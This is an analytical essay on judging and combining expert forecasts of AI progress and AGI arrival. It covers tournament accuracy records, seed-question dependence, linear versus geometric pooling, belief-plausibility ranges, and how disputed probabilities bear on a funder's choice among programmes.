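From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to four results in AI.

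| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but the superforecasters did better on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. In both fields the specialists expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them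 more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the AI results alone may not justify giving AI specialists more weight than generalists.

Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, each did at least as well as the typical participant. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend extrapolation. A planner can use the same test by including a trend extrapolation among the panel's forecasts, with a range based on how far past extrapolations have missed. A panellist who scores no better than the extrapolation may still be right about AGI, but hasn't shown special insight into AI progress.

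The tournament's organisers also tested whether accurate short-term forecasters share a particular view of long-term danger, which would give others a reason to move towards that view. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation of about 0.15 would normally reach significance, so a strong link is unlikely, but the study could have missed a weak one. The accuracy score also combined questions about AI with questions about nuclear weapons and carbon capture. A score based on AI alone might be more relevant to views of AI risk, but it would depend on very few questions.

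### Forecasts that events soon overtook

LEAP, the standing panel, is a better source of seed questions because many of its questions ask for ranges. The Classical Model can score panellists' 25%, 50% and 75% values, which divide the possible outcomes into four intervals, by checking how close each interval comes to containing a quarter of the actual outcomes. The score would show whether a panellist's middle ranges are too narrow, but not how well the panellist judges extreme outcomes.

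Murphy and colleagues report that in the first survey, in summer 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished research-style problems, to rise from 19% to 31% by the end of the year. It reached 29% in August. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that later that year the panel's median expert predicted scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within weeks of the survey closing.

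That miss is smaller than it sounds, at about three problems. According to a note beneath the results, the hard set contained 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two to what AI could already solve. An analyst who uses such a test as a seed is scoring experts on only a few problems.

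The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon had the same problem. Just before the survey closed, METR published a result that had already passed the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 (3 hours) and covered most of the growth that the experts (3.4 hours) and superforecasters (3.5 hours) expected. Forecasting Research also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

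The panel may be consistently too cautious, as these cases suggest, but anyone who checks the forecasts early will find only that kind of mistake. All the questions are about the highest result by some date, and a record can only rise. A forecast that is too low is therefore proved wrong as soon as a model beats it, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. The planner should wait for each deadline before scoring anyone, even when the answer seems obvious.

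### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics". The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems, one of which has already been solved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

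Two solutions arrived within 15 months. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gave a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The Riemann proof gets more attention, but the Navier–Stokes proof needed less human help.

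The answer for 2027 will be "no", although AI solved two of the problems in 2026, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The 10% and 20% forecasts should therefore not be recorded as failures. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains the rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Neither proof can meet the two-year condition before late 2028. Mayland had noticed this rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2%.

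The answer for 2030 is uncertain too. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with no explanatory paper. If the institute insists on a conventional publication, the two-year wait hasn't started. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier, more than seven years passed between publication and the award. A similar wait after publication in 2027 would last until 2034.

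So two experts could each have said 5% for 2030 and receive the same score for opposite reasons. One might have expected a proof by then but thought the institute would act too slowly, while the other might have thought language models incapable of the work. Low forecasters in the *Wave 2* report made both arguments. Some wrote that such problems needed entirely new kinds of system, and a domain expert wrote that current AI could not do creative mathematics of this sort at all. Most high forecasters thought incremental improvements would be enough, especially with tools such as Lean and human collaborators, which is a fair description of how Alpöge and Claude worked.

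The written reasons are therefore better evidence here than the percentages. They show that some sceptics were wrong about something central to the scaling dispute, whatever the Clay Institute decides. The September proof looks like a result of scaling, but the evidence is less clear because outsiders cannot check whether the model's design was also new. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes an unreleased model, in training only since late August, with as many as 10,000 agents working at once for about 88 hours.

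Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the panel's median. Mayland based this mainly on a remark by Demis Hassabis in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis was a chief executive with a product to promote, so Mayland had to decide whether to believe him. His estimate was off by only a few months, though a rival company solved the problem first. An analyst who discounted every statement from an AI company would have ignored the most useful evidence.

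Suppose the institute accepts one of the proofs in time and the 2030 forecast resolves "yes". A quarter of the experts had given that outcome a probability of at least 50%, and another quarter had given it 10% or less. A 50% forecast gives the outcome five times the probability that a 10% forecast does, so a planner who had trusted two such forecasters equally should then favor the one who said 50% by about five to one. This is useful evidence but not proof, because events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten, and a single result cannot show whether an expert's 10% forecasts come true at that rate.

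Small changes in wording matter as much here as in the AGI surveys. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof probably fails the first condition, because Alpöge guided the search. A planner who wants a seed about mathematical ability should ask when a named organisation will confirm a computer-checked proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed the Riemann proof this way within a day.

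### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In its review, the AI Futures Project put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |

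The programming score had started at 72%, so it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Respondents to the separate 2025 survey of AI forecasters, who had underestimated both revenue and hacking ability, also overestimated progress on this test. They predicted 88% by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. Forecasters therefore sometimes overestimate benchmark progress, so a planner shouldn't move every panellist's dates earlier to correct for underestimation.

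The grade of 65% depends on the averaging method. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown roughly on schedule, so the writers averaged within categories first and got a lower figure. This is sensible, since they regard compute as a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do. They also deserve credit for choosing the less flattering number. But one person's judgement about categories moved the grade by up to 19 points, and few forecasters will be this strict when grading their own predictions.

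Their forecast of coding time horizons is even harder to grade. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they published. The two figures differ because the published curve contained an error. The planner should score the published curve, because if experts could substitute the forecast they had meant to make, the scores would measure how well they explain their errors instead of how well they forecast.

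An error of this size in the scenario's first year also matters less to the planner than to the forecasters, because it lowers the forecasters' scores without changing which future they expect. The scenario described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. All these dates fall before 2035, so they would belong to the early future if scaled current methods led to superintelligence.

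A much sharper test will come soon. In a typical run of the scenario's model, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks (around 120 hours) by the end of 2026, if events keep to the scenario's pace. That is 35 times the LEAP experts' median of 3.4 hours. The two camps seldom disagree so much about a number that will be published so soon. METR's longer tasks may complicate the comparison.

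Other published records are less useful for scoring. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) examines an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and judges three of its major claims on track, one wrong and four undecided. Neither record attaches probabilities to the predictions, so the Classical Model can't use them. The State of AI Report's 48% hit rate would be excellent if each prediction had seemed to have a one-in-five chance, but poor if everyone had expected them all to come true.

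### Why a good score may not carry over to AGI

The closest evidence to a direct test is the tournament's finding that short-term accuracy was unrelated to views on long-term risk. Participants also estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts put it at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. This will be one of the first AGI forecasts from a large panel to be resolved, though the result depends on one person's opinion.

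Testing forecasters on more questions over the next few months won't show how well they predict over long horizons. Most trends continue for a year or two, so anyone who extends them gets good scores. The scaling dispute is about whether the present trend will last and lead to general intelligence. Suppose one expert is certain the trend will hold, and another sees a 10% chance each year that it breaks. After three more years of steady progress, the evidence would favour the first expert by only 1.4 to 1, because the second gave such a run a 73% chance. Yet over the nine years to the end of 2035, the first is certain of unbroken progress and the second gives it a 39% chance.

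Many of the published records also test the ability to forecast benchmark scores. That requires knowing how fast scores are rising, what the companies plan to release and how high scores can go, but someone can know all this and have no idea whether scaling is enough for AGI. Part (c) of the target question is which method will reach AGI first, and none of the forecasts in these records was about that.

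Some LEAP questions are closer to the dispute. In the *Wave 2* survey, the experts forecast what share of the panel, at the end of 2030, would call each of several weaknesses a serious limitation of the best AI. The median forecasts were 20% for memory, 30% for reasoning, 50% for the ability to generalise and 55% for metacognition, which includes a system's knowledge of what it doesn't know. Panellists who expected the weaknesses to last often argued that overcoming them would take entirely new designs. Scores on these questions would be much better evidence of an expert's judgement of scaling than scores on FrontierMath, but they won't be available until 2031, and the answers will come from the panel's own votes.

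Bad scores on short-term forecasts probably tell us more about an expert's long-term forecasts than good scores do. If an expert's ranges for next year's results are far too narrow, there is little reason to think they will be less overconfident about 2050. Well-judged ranges for next year may not carry over to AGI, because experts get much more feedback on short-term questions than anyone has had on AGI. Planners can therefore use seed questions to identify overconfident experts, but should be more cautious about using them to decide whose forecast to rely on.

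### When many seeds count as few

If the four AI results from the 2022 tournament were independent, they would be strong evidence for the experts over the superforecasters. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives a chance of all four results of about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', a ratio of about 65 to 1.

But the results were not independent. Rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them, and both groups were surprised mainly by its speed. In the extreme case, the pace of AI progress alone determines all four results, and any pace fast enough for olympiad gold also produces the three benchmark scores. The chance of all four is then the chance of the gold medal, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. The evidence still favours the experts, but by less than 4 to 1.

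The accuracy score in the Classical Model assumes independence too. For a calibrated expert with independent seeds, the statistic T averages about 3. Calleo shows that if the seeds tend to surprise people together, the average rises to 3 times the design effect, which is the factor by which dependence shrinks the number of independent seeds:

effective number of seeds = N / design effect

The simplest correction is to divide T by the design effect before looking up the accuracy score. In Calleo's simulations, dependence distorted the results most when there were many seeds. With ten seeds and strong dependence, 14% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that only about 5% should fail. With 100 seeds, 68% failed, because the same surprise recurred across the extra seeds and was counted each time as new evidence against the expert.

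Adding seeds therefore helps much less than one would expect. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least ρ, then for ranges with 5%, 50% and 95% values:

effective number of seeds < 3.7 / ρ

With a correlation of 0.25, any number of seeds is worth at most about 15 independent ones, and with 0.5 the limit is about seven. Short lists are worth less than the limit. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, Calleo's formula makes ten seeds worth about three and a half independent ones and twenty seeds worth about four, so a panel that added ten more benchmark questions to its first ten would gain the equivalent of only about half an independent seed.

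In the illustrative panel, Expert C lost almost all influence because four of ten answers exceeded C's 95% values. If one unexpectedly strong model caused all four, C was wrong once rather than four times. The table shows the weights after dividing each expert's T by a design effect of 2 or 4, with everything else unchanged.

| Design effect | Effective seeds | Accuracy of A, B, C | Weights of A, B, C |
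|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.83, 0.30, 0.006 | 0.69, 0.30, 0.01 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.93, 0.61, 0.10 | 0.51, 0.40, 0.10 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.97, 0.82, 0.37 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.26 |

C's weight rises from 1% to 10% at a design effect of 2, and to 26% at a design effect of 4. Both values are plausible. By Calleo's formula, ten seeds have a design effect of 2 if every pair has a correlation of about 0.3, and 4 if the correlation is about two-thirds. Questions about AI adoption and chip prices might have the lower correlation, and a list of benchmark scores could well have the higher one.

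As the design effect grows, the correction moves everyone's accuracy score towards 1, so only the information scores separate the experts. At a design effect of 8, C would have the largest of the three weights, 0.36, only because C gave the narrowest ranges. A cut-off might not prevent this, because C's corrected accuracy passes the usual 0.05 once the design effect exceeds about 1.6. When the seeds are worth only two or three independent ones, the planner does better to drop performance weights and count everyone equally. The weights are already close to equal at a design effect of 4.

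The planner first needs a rough estimate of the design effect. Calleo describes each seed by attributes such as what it measures, where and when, and assumes that seeds sharing more attributes are more strongly correlated. For AI, the attributes could be the type of measure, the company and the quarter. A statistical procedure then estimates the correlation from how the true answers rank within each expert's ranges. By this estimate, the 18 to 21 seeds in each of three social-science studies (on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil markets and growth) gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent seeds. However, the conclusions about individual experts changed with the choice of attributes, and a panel of three experts with ten seeds would give a far less reliable estimate.

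No procedure can fully solve the problem from one set of answers. If all the true values come out above an expert's medians, the expert may be too cautious about AI, or 2026 may have been an unusual year. Either would produce the same data. The Pioneer quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying of the Millennium problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." If the people running the system did not expect the result a week before it came, an outside expert's failure to foresee it is weak evidence about that expert in particular.

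Seeds from several different years would help, since one year's surprise would then affect only some of them. A panellist who has answered LEAP's surveys since 2025 may already have such a record, and the planner can ask for it. Seeds from other fields would be more independent but less relevant. Hydrogen prices, for example, don't depend on the pace of AI progress, so forecasting them well is little evidence of understanding it. The planner has to accept some dependence to get relevant seeds, and can allow for it by calculating the weights at design effects of 1, 2 and 4. If C's influence on the final forecast changes a great deal between them, the seeds aren't enough to determine how much C should count.

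## Combining a divided panel without hiding the division

The panel's three invented experts disagree about the early future, in which scaled current methods reach AGI by 2035. Expert A gives it an 80% chance, B 30% and C 5%. Equal weights give a combined probability of 38%, and the performance weights calculated earlier give 64%. A planner who sees only one of these combined figures won't know that one expert considers the early future likely and another has almost ruled it out.

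The pooling rule, the formula for merging the experts' distributions, partly determines how much of that division survives. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues reviewed the research in *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) and found no consensus on the best rule and no established theory for choosing one. The planner therefore has to look at what each rule does to a panel like this one.

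### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

The Classical Model's linear pool averages probabilities. Averaging the experts' quantiles (their 5%, 50% and 95% values) is simpler because it needs no fitted curves, and many people do it without realising they have chosen a pooling rule.

Cooke and colleagues call averaging experts' quantiles "a very common and rather severe mistake" and illustrate the danger with two experts. One is 90% sure that a quantity is between 0 and 1, and the other is 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging their quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's own range, and both experts would bet heavily against it. If the second expert had said 1,000 to 1,001, the result would be 500 to 501, still one unit wide.

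Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains the problem with a formula for the linear pool with equal weights:

variance of the pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

The first term is the experts' own uncertainty and the second is their disagreement. If both experts in the example have bell-shaped (normal) curves, the first term is about 0.09 and the second is 25. The variance of the quantile average never exceeds the first term, however far apart the experts are, so the method discards the disagreement.

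The same thing can happen with AGI dates if another panel is split into two equal camps. The fast camp's 5%, 50% and 95% values might be 2028, 2031 and 2034, and the slow camp's 2060, 2069 and 2090. Averaging them gives 2044, 2050 and 2062. But the fast camp sees only a 5% chance that AGI arrives after 2034, and the slow camp only a 5% chance that it arrives before 2060, so the panel as a whole gives at most 5% to the period from 2035 to 2059. A planner who used the averaged dates would treat AGI by 2035 as almost impossible, while under the linear pool it has about a 50% chance.

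The linear pool keeps both peaks because it adds the experts' weighted curves together, so a date that one camp thinks likely stays likely in proportion to that camp's weight. But the pool's median still falls between the peaks, on a date that neither camp thinks likely. "A median of 2050" is therefore uninformative under this rule too, and the planner has to look at the whole curve.

The LEAP experts' median of 2050 could come from a panel that mostly expects AGI around then or from one split like this. Readers cannot tell which from the quartiles that Forecasting Research published with it. Murphy and colleagues explain that such figures in LEAP's reports are medians of the experts' own 25% and 75% values, so they describe a typical expert's uncertainty, not the spread of the panel. The two can differ noticeably. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030,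 the medians of those values were 9% and 28%, while the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

Averaging quantiles has also done poorly on data from past panels. Cooke extended the earlier check of 33 studies to 49, and the averaged ranges failed a standard calibration test in 28 of them, while the equal-weight linear pool failed in two. Averaging quantiles can also distort central estimates. In an exercise at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of the linear pool was close to 200.

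In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) defend averaging quantiles, which gives the same mean as the linear pool and always a narrower distribution. They support it with professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Forecasters of next year's inflation tend to use similar models and differ by small amounts, so the truth may well lie between them. McAndrew and colleagues also cite a proof that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is necessarily overdispersed, or too wide. This matters less when the experts are overconfident, as most of those in Cooke's studies were, because the extra width offsets some of their overconfidence.

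### The geometric pool

To calculate the geometric pool for a yes-or-no question, the analyst converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts the result back to a probability. Expert A's odds on the early future are 4, B's are 0.43 and C's are 0.053. Their geometric mean is 0.45, which is a probability of 31%.

The rule's main advantage is that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose all three experts agree that a new test result is twice as likely if the early future is coming as if it is not. Each doubles their odds on that future, and the geometric pool rises to 47% whether the planner pools before or after the update. The linear pool gives 48% if the experts update first and 55% if the planner pools first. This discrepancy disappears if the planner also gives more weight to the experts who had thought the result more likely, so it is a reason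 to revise the weights rather than abandon the linear pool.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the linear pool can be justified on procedural grounds, as a fair way to give everyone a say, but not on epistemic grounds, as a way to combine what people know. To combine knowledge, they favour the geometric pool when experts interpret shared information, and multiplying the experts' probabilities when each has private information. Researchers on scaling mostly read the same papers and test the same models, which favours the geometric pool. The geometric pool has also often done slightly better than plain averaging on short-term yes-or-no questions.

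The geometric pool has serious drawbacks for a divided panel, though. If C's forecast fell from 5% to 0.1%, the linear pool would drop from 38% to 37%, but the geometric pool would drop from 31% to 11%. A forecast of zero from any one expert would make the geometric pool zero. This sensitivity helps if C has inside information but hurts if C is merely overconfident, as C's seed answers suggest. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a reader who doesn't know which of two experts to trust, when one says 1% and the other 10%. It recommends the plain average, 5.5%, over the geometric pool's result of about 3.2%. The same reasoning applies to a planner who cannot tell whether A or C understands scaling better.

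The geometric pool can also change its answer when the planner merges two outcomes into one. Suppose one expert gives the early, middle and late futures 50%, 45% and 5%, and another gives them 50%, 5% and 45%. The geometric pool puts the early future at 63%, because the experts disagree about the other two. If the planner merges the middle and late futures, it puts the early future at 50%. The linear pool gives 50% either way. The geometric pool doesn't avoid the trap with ranges either. If the two experts who answered 0 to 1 and 10 to 11 have bell-shaped curves, it also gives 5 to 6.

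| Rule | When it suits | Result for two distant camps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | The planner doesn't know which expert to trust | Two peaks |
| Geometric pool | Experts interpret the same evidence, and none gives careless near-zero forecasts | Usually concentrated where the forecasts overlap, even if both camps think that unlikely |
| Average of quantiles | Experts use similar models and differ by small errors | One peak between the camps |

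The linear pool is the best default for the scaling dispute. The planner can calculate the geometric pool as a check. A large gap between the two usually means an expert gave a probability near 0 or 100%, and the interviewer should then ask that expert for reasons.

### How much of the forecast comes from the seeds

In the illustrative panel, the choice of weights matters more than the choice between these two rules.

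| Weights | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 38% | 31% |
| Performance, independent seeds | 64% | 66% |
| Performance, design effect 2 | 53% | 52% |
| Performance, design effect 4 | 42% | 36% |

The experts' forecasts and their answers to the seeds are the same in every row. Under the linear pool, performance weights raise the probability of the early future 26 points above the equal-weight figure. A design effect of 2 removes nearly half of that increase, and a design effect of 4 removes about 85%. The 64% figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the seeds were independent, which the analyst can't check with only ten seeds.

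Small changes in the seed questions or their outcomes have effects of similar size. If the one seed question that separates B's counts from A's had resolved the other way, the pooled forecast would be 52%. Replacing the questions that C missed with the four adoption questions described earlier would make it 40%.

The correction for dependence generally moves the forecast towards equal weights, whichever camp that favours. It lowers the forecast here only because A has both the best score and the highest forecast. If A had said 5% and C 80%, performance weights would give 13%, and a design effect of 4 would raise that to 34%. When the planner has no good estimate of the design effect, the reasonable course is to use the whole range from 38% to 64% when choosing investments.

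### Does it make sense to average incompatible theories?

Someone might object that 38% is meaningless because no theory of AI implies it, and an expert who thinks scaling is enough and one who thinks language models are the wrong kind of system can't both be right. Cooke cites Morgan and others, who advise against combining experts' distributions unless a policy requires it.

The objection is right about averaging dates. If one theory implies AGI in 2031 and another implies 2069, neither gives any reason to expect it in 2050. The linear pool does something different, which is to treat the planner as uncertain about which expert's account is correct:

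P(early) = Σ w × P(early according to the expert)

Here w is the planner's probability that the expert's account is right. If one weather forecast gives a 90% chance of rain and another gives 10%, a traveller with no reason to prefer either can sensibly act on a 50% chance. The 50% reflects the traveller's uncertainty about which forecast is right, not a belief that the atmosphere is halfway between two states.

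This reply works only if the weights mean what the formula requires. Performance weights don't measure that directly, since an expert can give well-judged ranges for revenue while holding a false theory of intelligence. All the experts could also be wrong. If the planner weights A, B and C equally but reserves a 20% chance that none of their accounts is correct, the probability of the early future could be anywhere from 31% to 51%, depending on how likely that future is if all three are wrong. Morgan's advice is also sound for many purposes. A funder choosing between projects may find that the same one does best under both A's forecast and C's, and so doesn't need to combine them.

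### What to report besides one number

A useful report shows the disagreement and lets readers recalculate the result with their own weights. For the illustrative panel, it could contain the following.

| Item | Early future |
|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | A 80%, B 30%, C 5% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 38% |
| Linear pool, performance weights | 64%, falling to 53% and 42% at design effects of 2 and 4 |
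| Equal weights, leaving out A, B or C | 18%, 43% or 55% |
| Share of variance due to disagreement | 41% with equal weights, 24% with performance weights |

On a larger panel, the planner can group experts into camps instead of treating each one separately. The planner should define the camps by the experts' reasons, such as whether they think a new method is necessary, because grouping them by forecast would create camps even if their views varied smoothly. The report should also show the full mixture over arrival dates for AGI, including the chance that it arrives by 2030, 2035 and 2050 and the chance that it never does.

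The planner should complete each expert's calculation before pooling the results. The probability of the early future is the chance of AGI by 2035 multiplied by the chance that scaling is what produces it. Suppose one expert gives 90% for both parts and another gives 20% and 25%. Their forecasts for the early future are 81% and 5%, which average 43%. Averaging each part first and then multiplying gives only 32%, because it ignores that the expert who expects AGI soon also expects scaling to produce it.

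Median probabilities for separate categories need not add up to 100%, so Murphy and colleagues report averages for their slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. A planner who publishes probabilities for the three futures should do the same.

For a yes-or-no question, the total variance of a linear pool is p(1 − p), where p is the pooled probability. With equal weights, this is 0.236 for the illustrative panel. Disagreement accounts for 41% of that total, since the variance of the three forecasts around their mean is 0.097. If each expert were equally likely to have the right account, learning which one did would remove that 41% on average. The other 59% would remain, because the experts are themselves unsure.

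Performance weights reduce the share to 24%, mainly because they give C so little weight. A low share may therefore mean only that the analyst has given the dissenters almost no weight, so the report should always include the equal-weight share.

LEAP's 2025 figure of 51% is an average over all the questions on which panellists could express their uncertainty. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three values, mixed the curves and split the variance of the mixture. Disagreement accounted for 47% of the variance for AI-assisted work hours in 2030, and 59% for AI-discovered drugs' share of that year's sales of recently approved drugs. The researchers also had to guess the shape of each curve below the 25% value and above the 75% value, and those tails can contribute much of the variance. LEAP's figure shows that disagreement among AI experts is large, but a planner should recalculate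 the share for a panel on AGI.

### Belief and plausibility instead of a probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that the trouble starts with asking for a single probability, which mixes up randomness and ignorance. In Lohn's example, an observer has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The observer might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. The evidence guarantees only that one side in six has a star, which Lohn calls the Belief, and allows as many as four in six, the Plausibility. The gap between the two comes from the unseen sides.

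Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first part, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. The ordinary probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two. Expert A's 80% could therefore mean (0.80, 0.20, 0) if A claims to know everything that matters, or (0.08, 0.02, 0.90) if A thinks the little evidence available points towards scaling.

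In the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, one group's probability of catastrophe was about 250 times the other's. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics were half certain that there would be no catastrophe and the concerned group was almost wholly ignorant about whether there would be one. They would then have disagreed about the evidence for safety but not about the evidence for danger. Nobody asked the groups the questions needed to test this, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

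To apply the method to the early future, suppose the planner considers each illustrative expert only 30% reliable, a figure that Lohn uses for illustration, and assigns the other 70% to ignorance. The three parts are then (0.24, 0.06, 0.70) for A, (0.09, 0.21, 0.70) for B and (0.015, 0.285, 0.70) for C. The next step is to multiply the experts' parts in every possible combination and add up the results:

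at least one expert for, none against = (0.94 × 0.79 × 0.715) − 0.70³ = 0.188

at least one expert against, none for = (0.76 × 0.91 × 0.985) − 0.70³ = 0.338

all three ignorant = 0.70³ = 0.343

The remaining 0.131 is conflict, where at least one expert is for and another is against. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Both treat the experts as independent sources of evidence. Lohn suggests a version of the geometric pool for experts who have read the same evidence. It takes the geometric mean of each part and rescales the results.

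| Reliability of each expert | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Dempster | 22% | 61% |
| 30% | Yager | 19% | 66% |
| 30% | Geometric | 7% | 83% |
| 60% | Dempster | 27% | 39% |
| 100% | Dempster | 8% | 8% |

The last row is far below the 38% average because Dempster's rule treats C's near-certainty as separate evidence against the early future and multiplies it by everyone else's doubts. Since the scaling experts share most of their evidence, the geometric row is the most appropriate of the three at 30% reliability, and its range of 7% to 83% reflects how little anyone knows. But the width of that range depends mostly on the reliability figure. The planner has to invent this figure, and it is even harder to check than the assumption about the seeds that it replaces.

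A range from 7% to 83% is hard for a decision-maker to use. It is compatible with almost any plan, advocates can quote whichever end suits them, and the planner cannot multiply it by a project's benefits to get one expected value. Standard seed scoring tests stated probabilities, so it would need changes before planners could use it to judge whose three-part answers deserve trust. Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts may be less accurate with these quantities because they have had less practice with them. The brief is meant more to improve how risk is communicated than how it is measured.

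A simpler alternative is to report a set of probabilities. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the philosophical literature, covers this approach alongside the linear and geometric pools. In its simplest form, the set for the early future runs from C's 5% to A's 80%. This requires no weights, but adding an expert can widen the set and never narrow it, so one extreme panellist can make it too wide to be useful. The range of 38% to 64% across reasonable weightings is narrower and more practical, as long as the planner doesn't describe it as the full extent of expert opinion.

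Lohn's two extra questions are still worth adding to the interview: how strong is the evidence that an event will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? If A and C both answer "weak" to both questions, their 80% and 5% are guesses based on similarly little evidence, and new evidence could change either estimate a lot. If both answer "strong", the planner can ask each to examine the other's evidence, but should not expect either to change their mind soon.

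## Choosing a strategy when the probabilities are disputed

The probability of the early future ranges from 38% to 64%, depending on how the illustrative panel is weighted. Before paying to narrow that range, a planner should check whether they would spend differently at 38% than at 64%.

Suppose a funder can afford only one of three programmes. The specialised programme develops safety methods for language models. The foundational research programme looks for principles that would apply to AI of any design. The general capacity programme funds skilled people and institutions that can work on whatever problems arise. The payoffs below are illustrative and measure benefit on an arbitrary scale.

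| Programme | Early | Middle | Late | Lowest payoff | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 90 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Foundational research | 10 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| General capacity | 60 | 55 | 45 | 45 | 30 |

### What each rule recommends

The standard rule is to maximise expected value, which is the sum of the payoffs after multiplying each by the probability of its future. Let p be the chance of the early future, and split the rest equally between the middle and late futures:

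specialised = 20 + 70p

foundational = 65 − 55p

general = 50 + 10p

The specialised programme has the highest expected value when p is above 0.50, general capacity when p is between 0.23 and 0.50, and foundational research when p is below 0.23.

| Weights | Early future | Specialised | Foundational | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 38% | 46.6 | 44.1 | **53.8** |
| Performance, design effect 4 | 42% | 49.4 | 41.9 | **54.2** |
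| Performance, design effect 2 | 53% | **57.1** | 35.9 | 55.3 |
| Performance, independent seeds | 64% | **64.8** | 29.8 | 56.4 |

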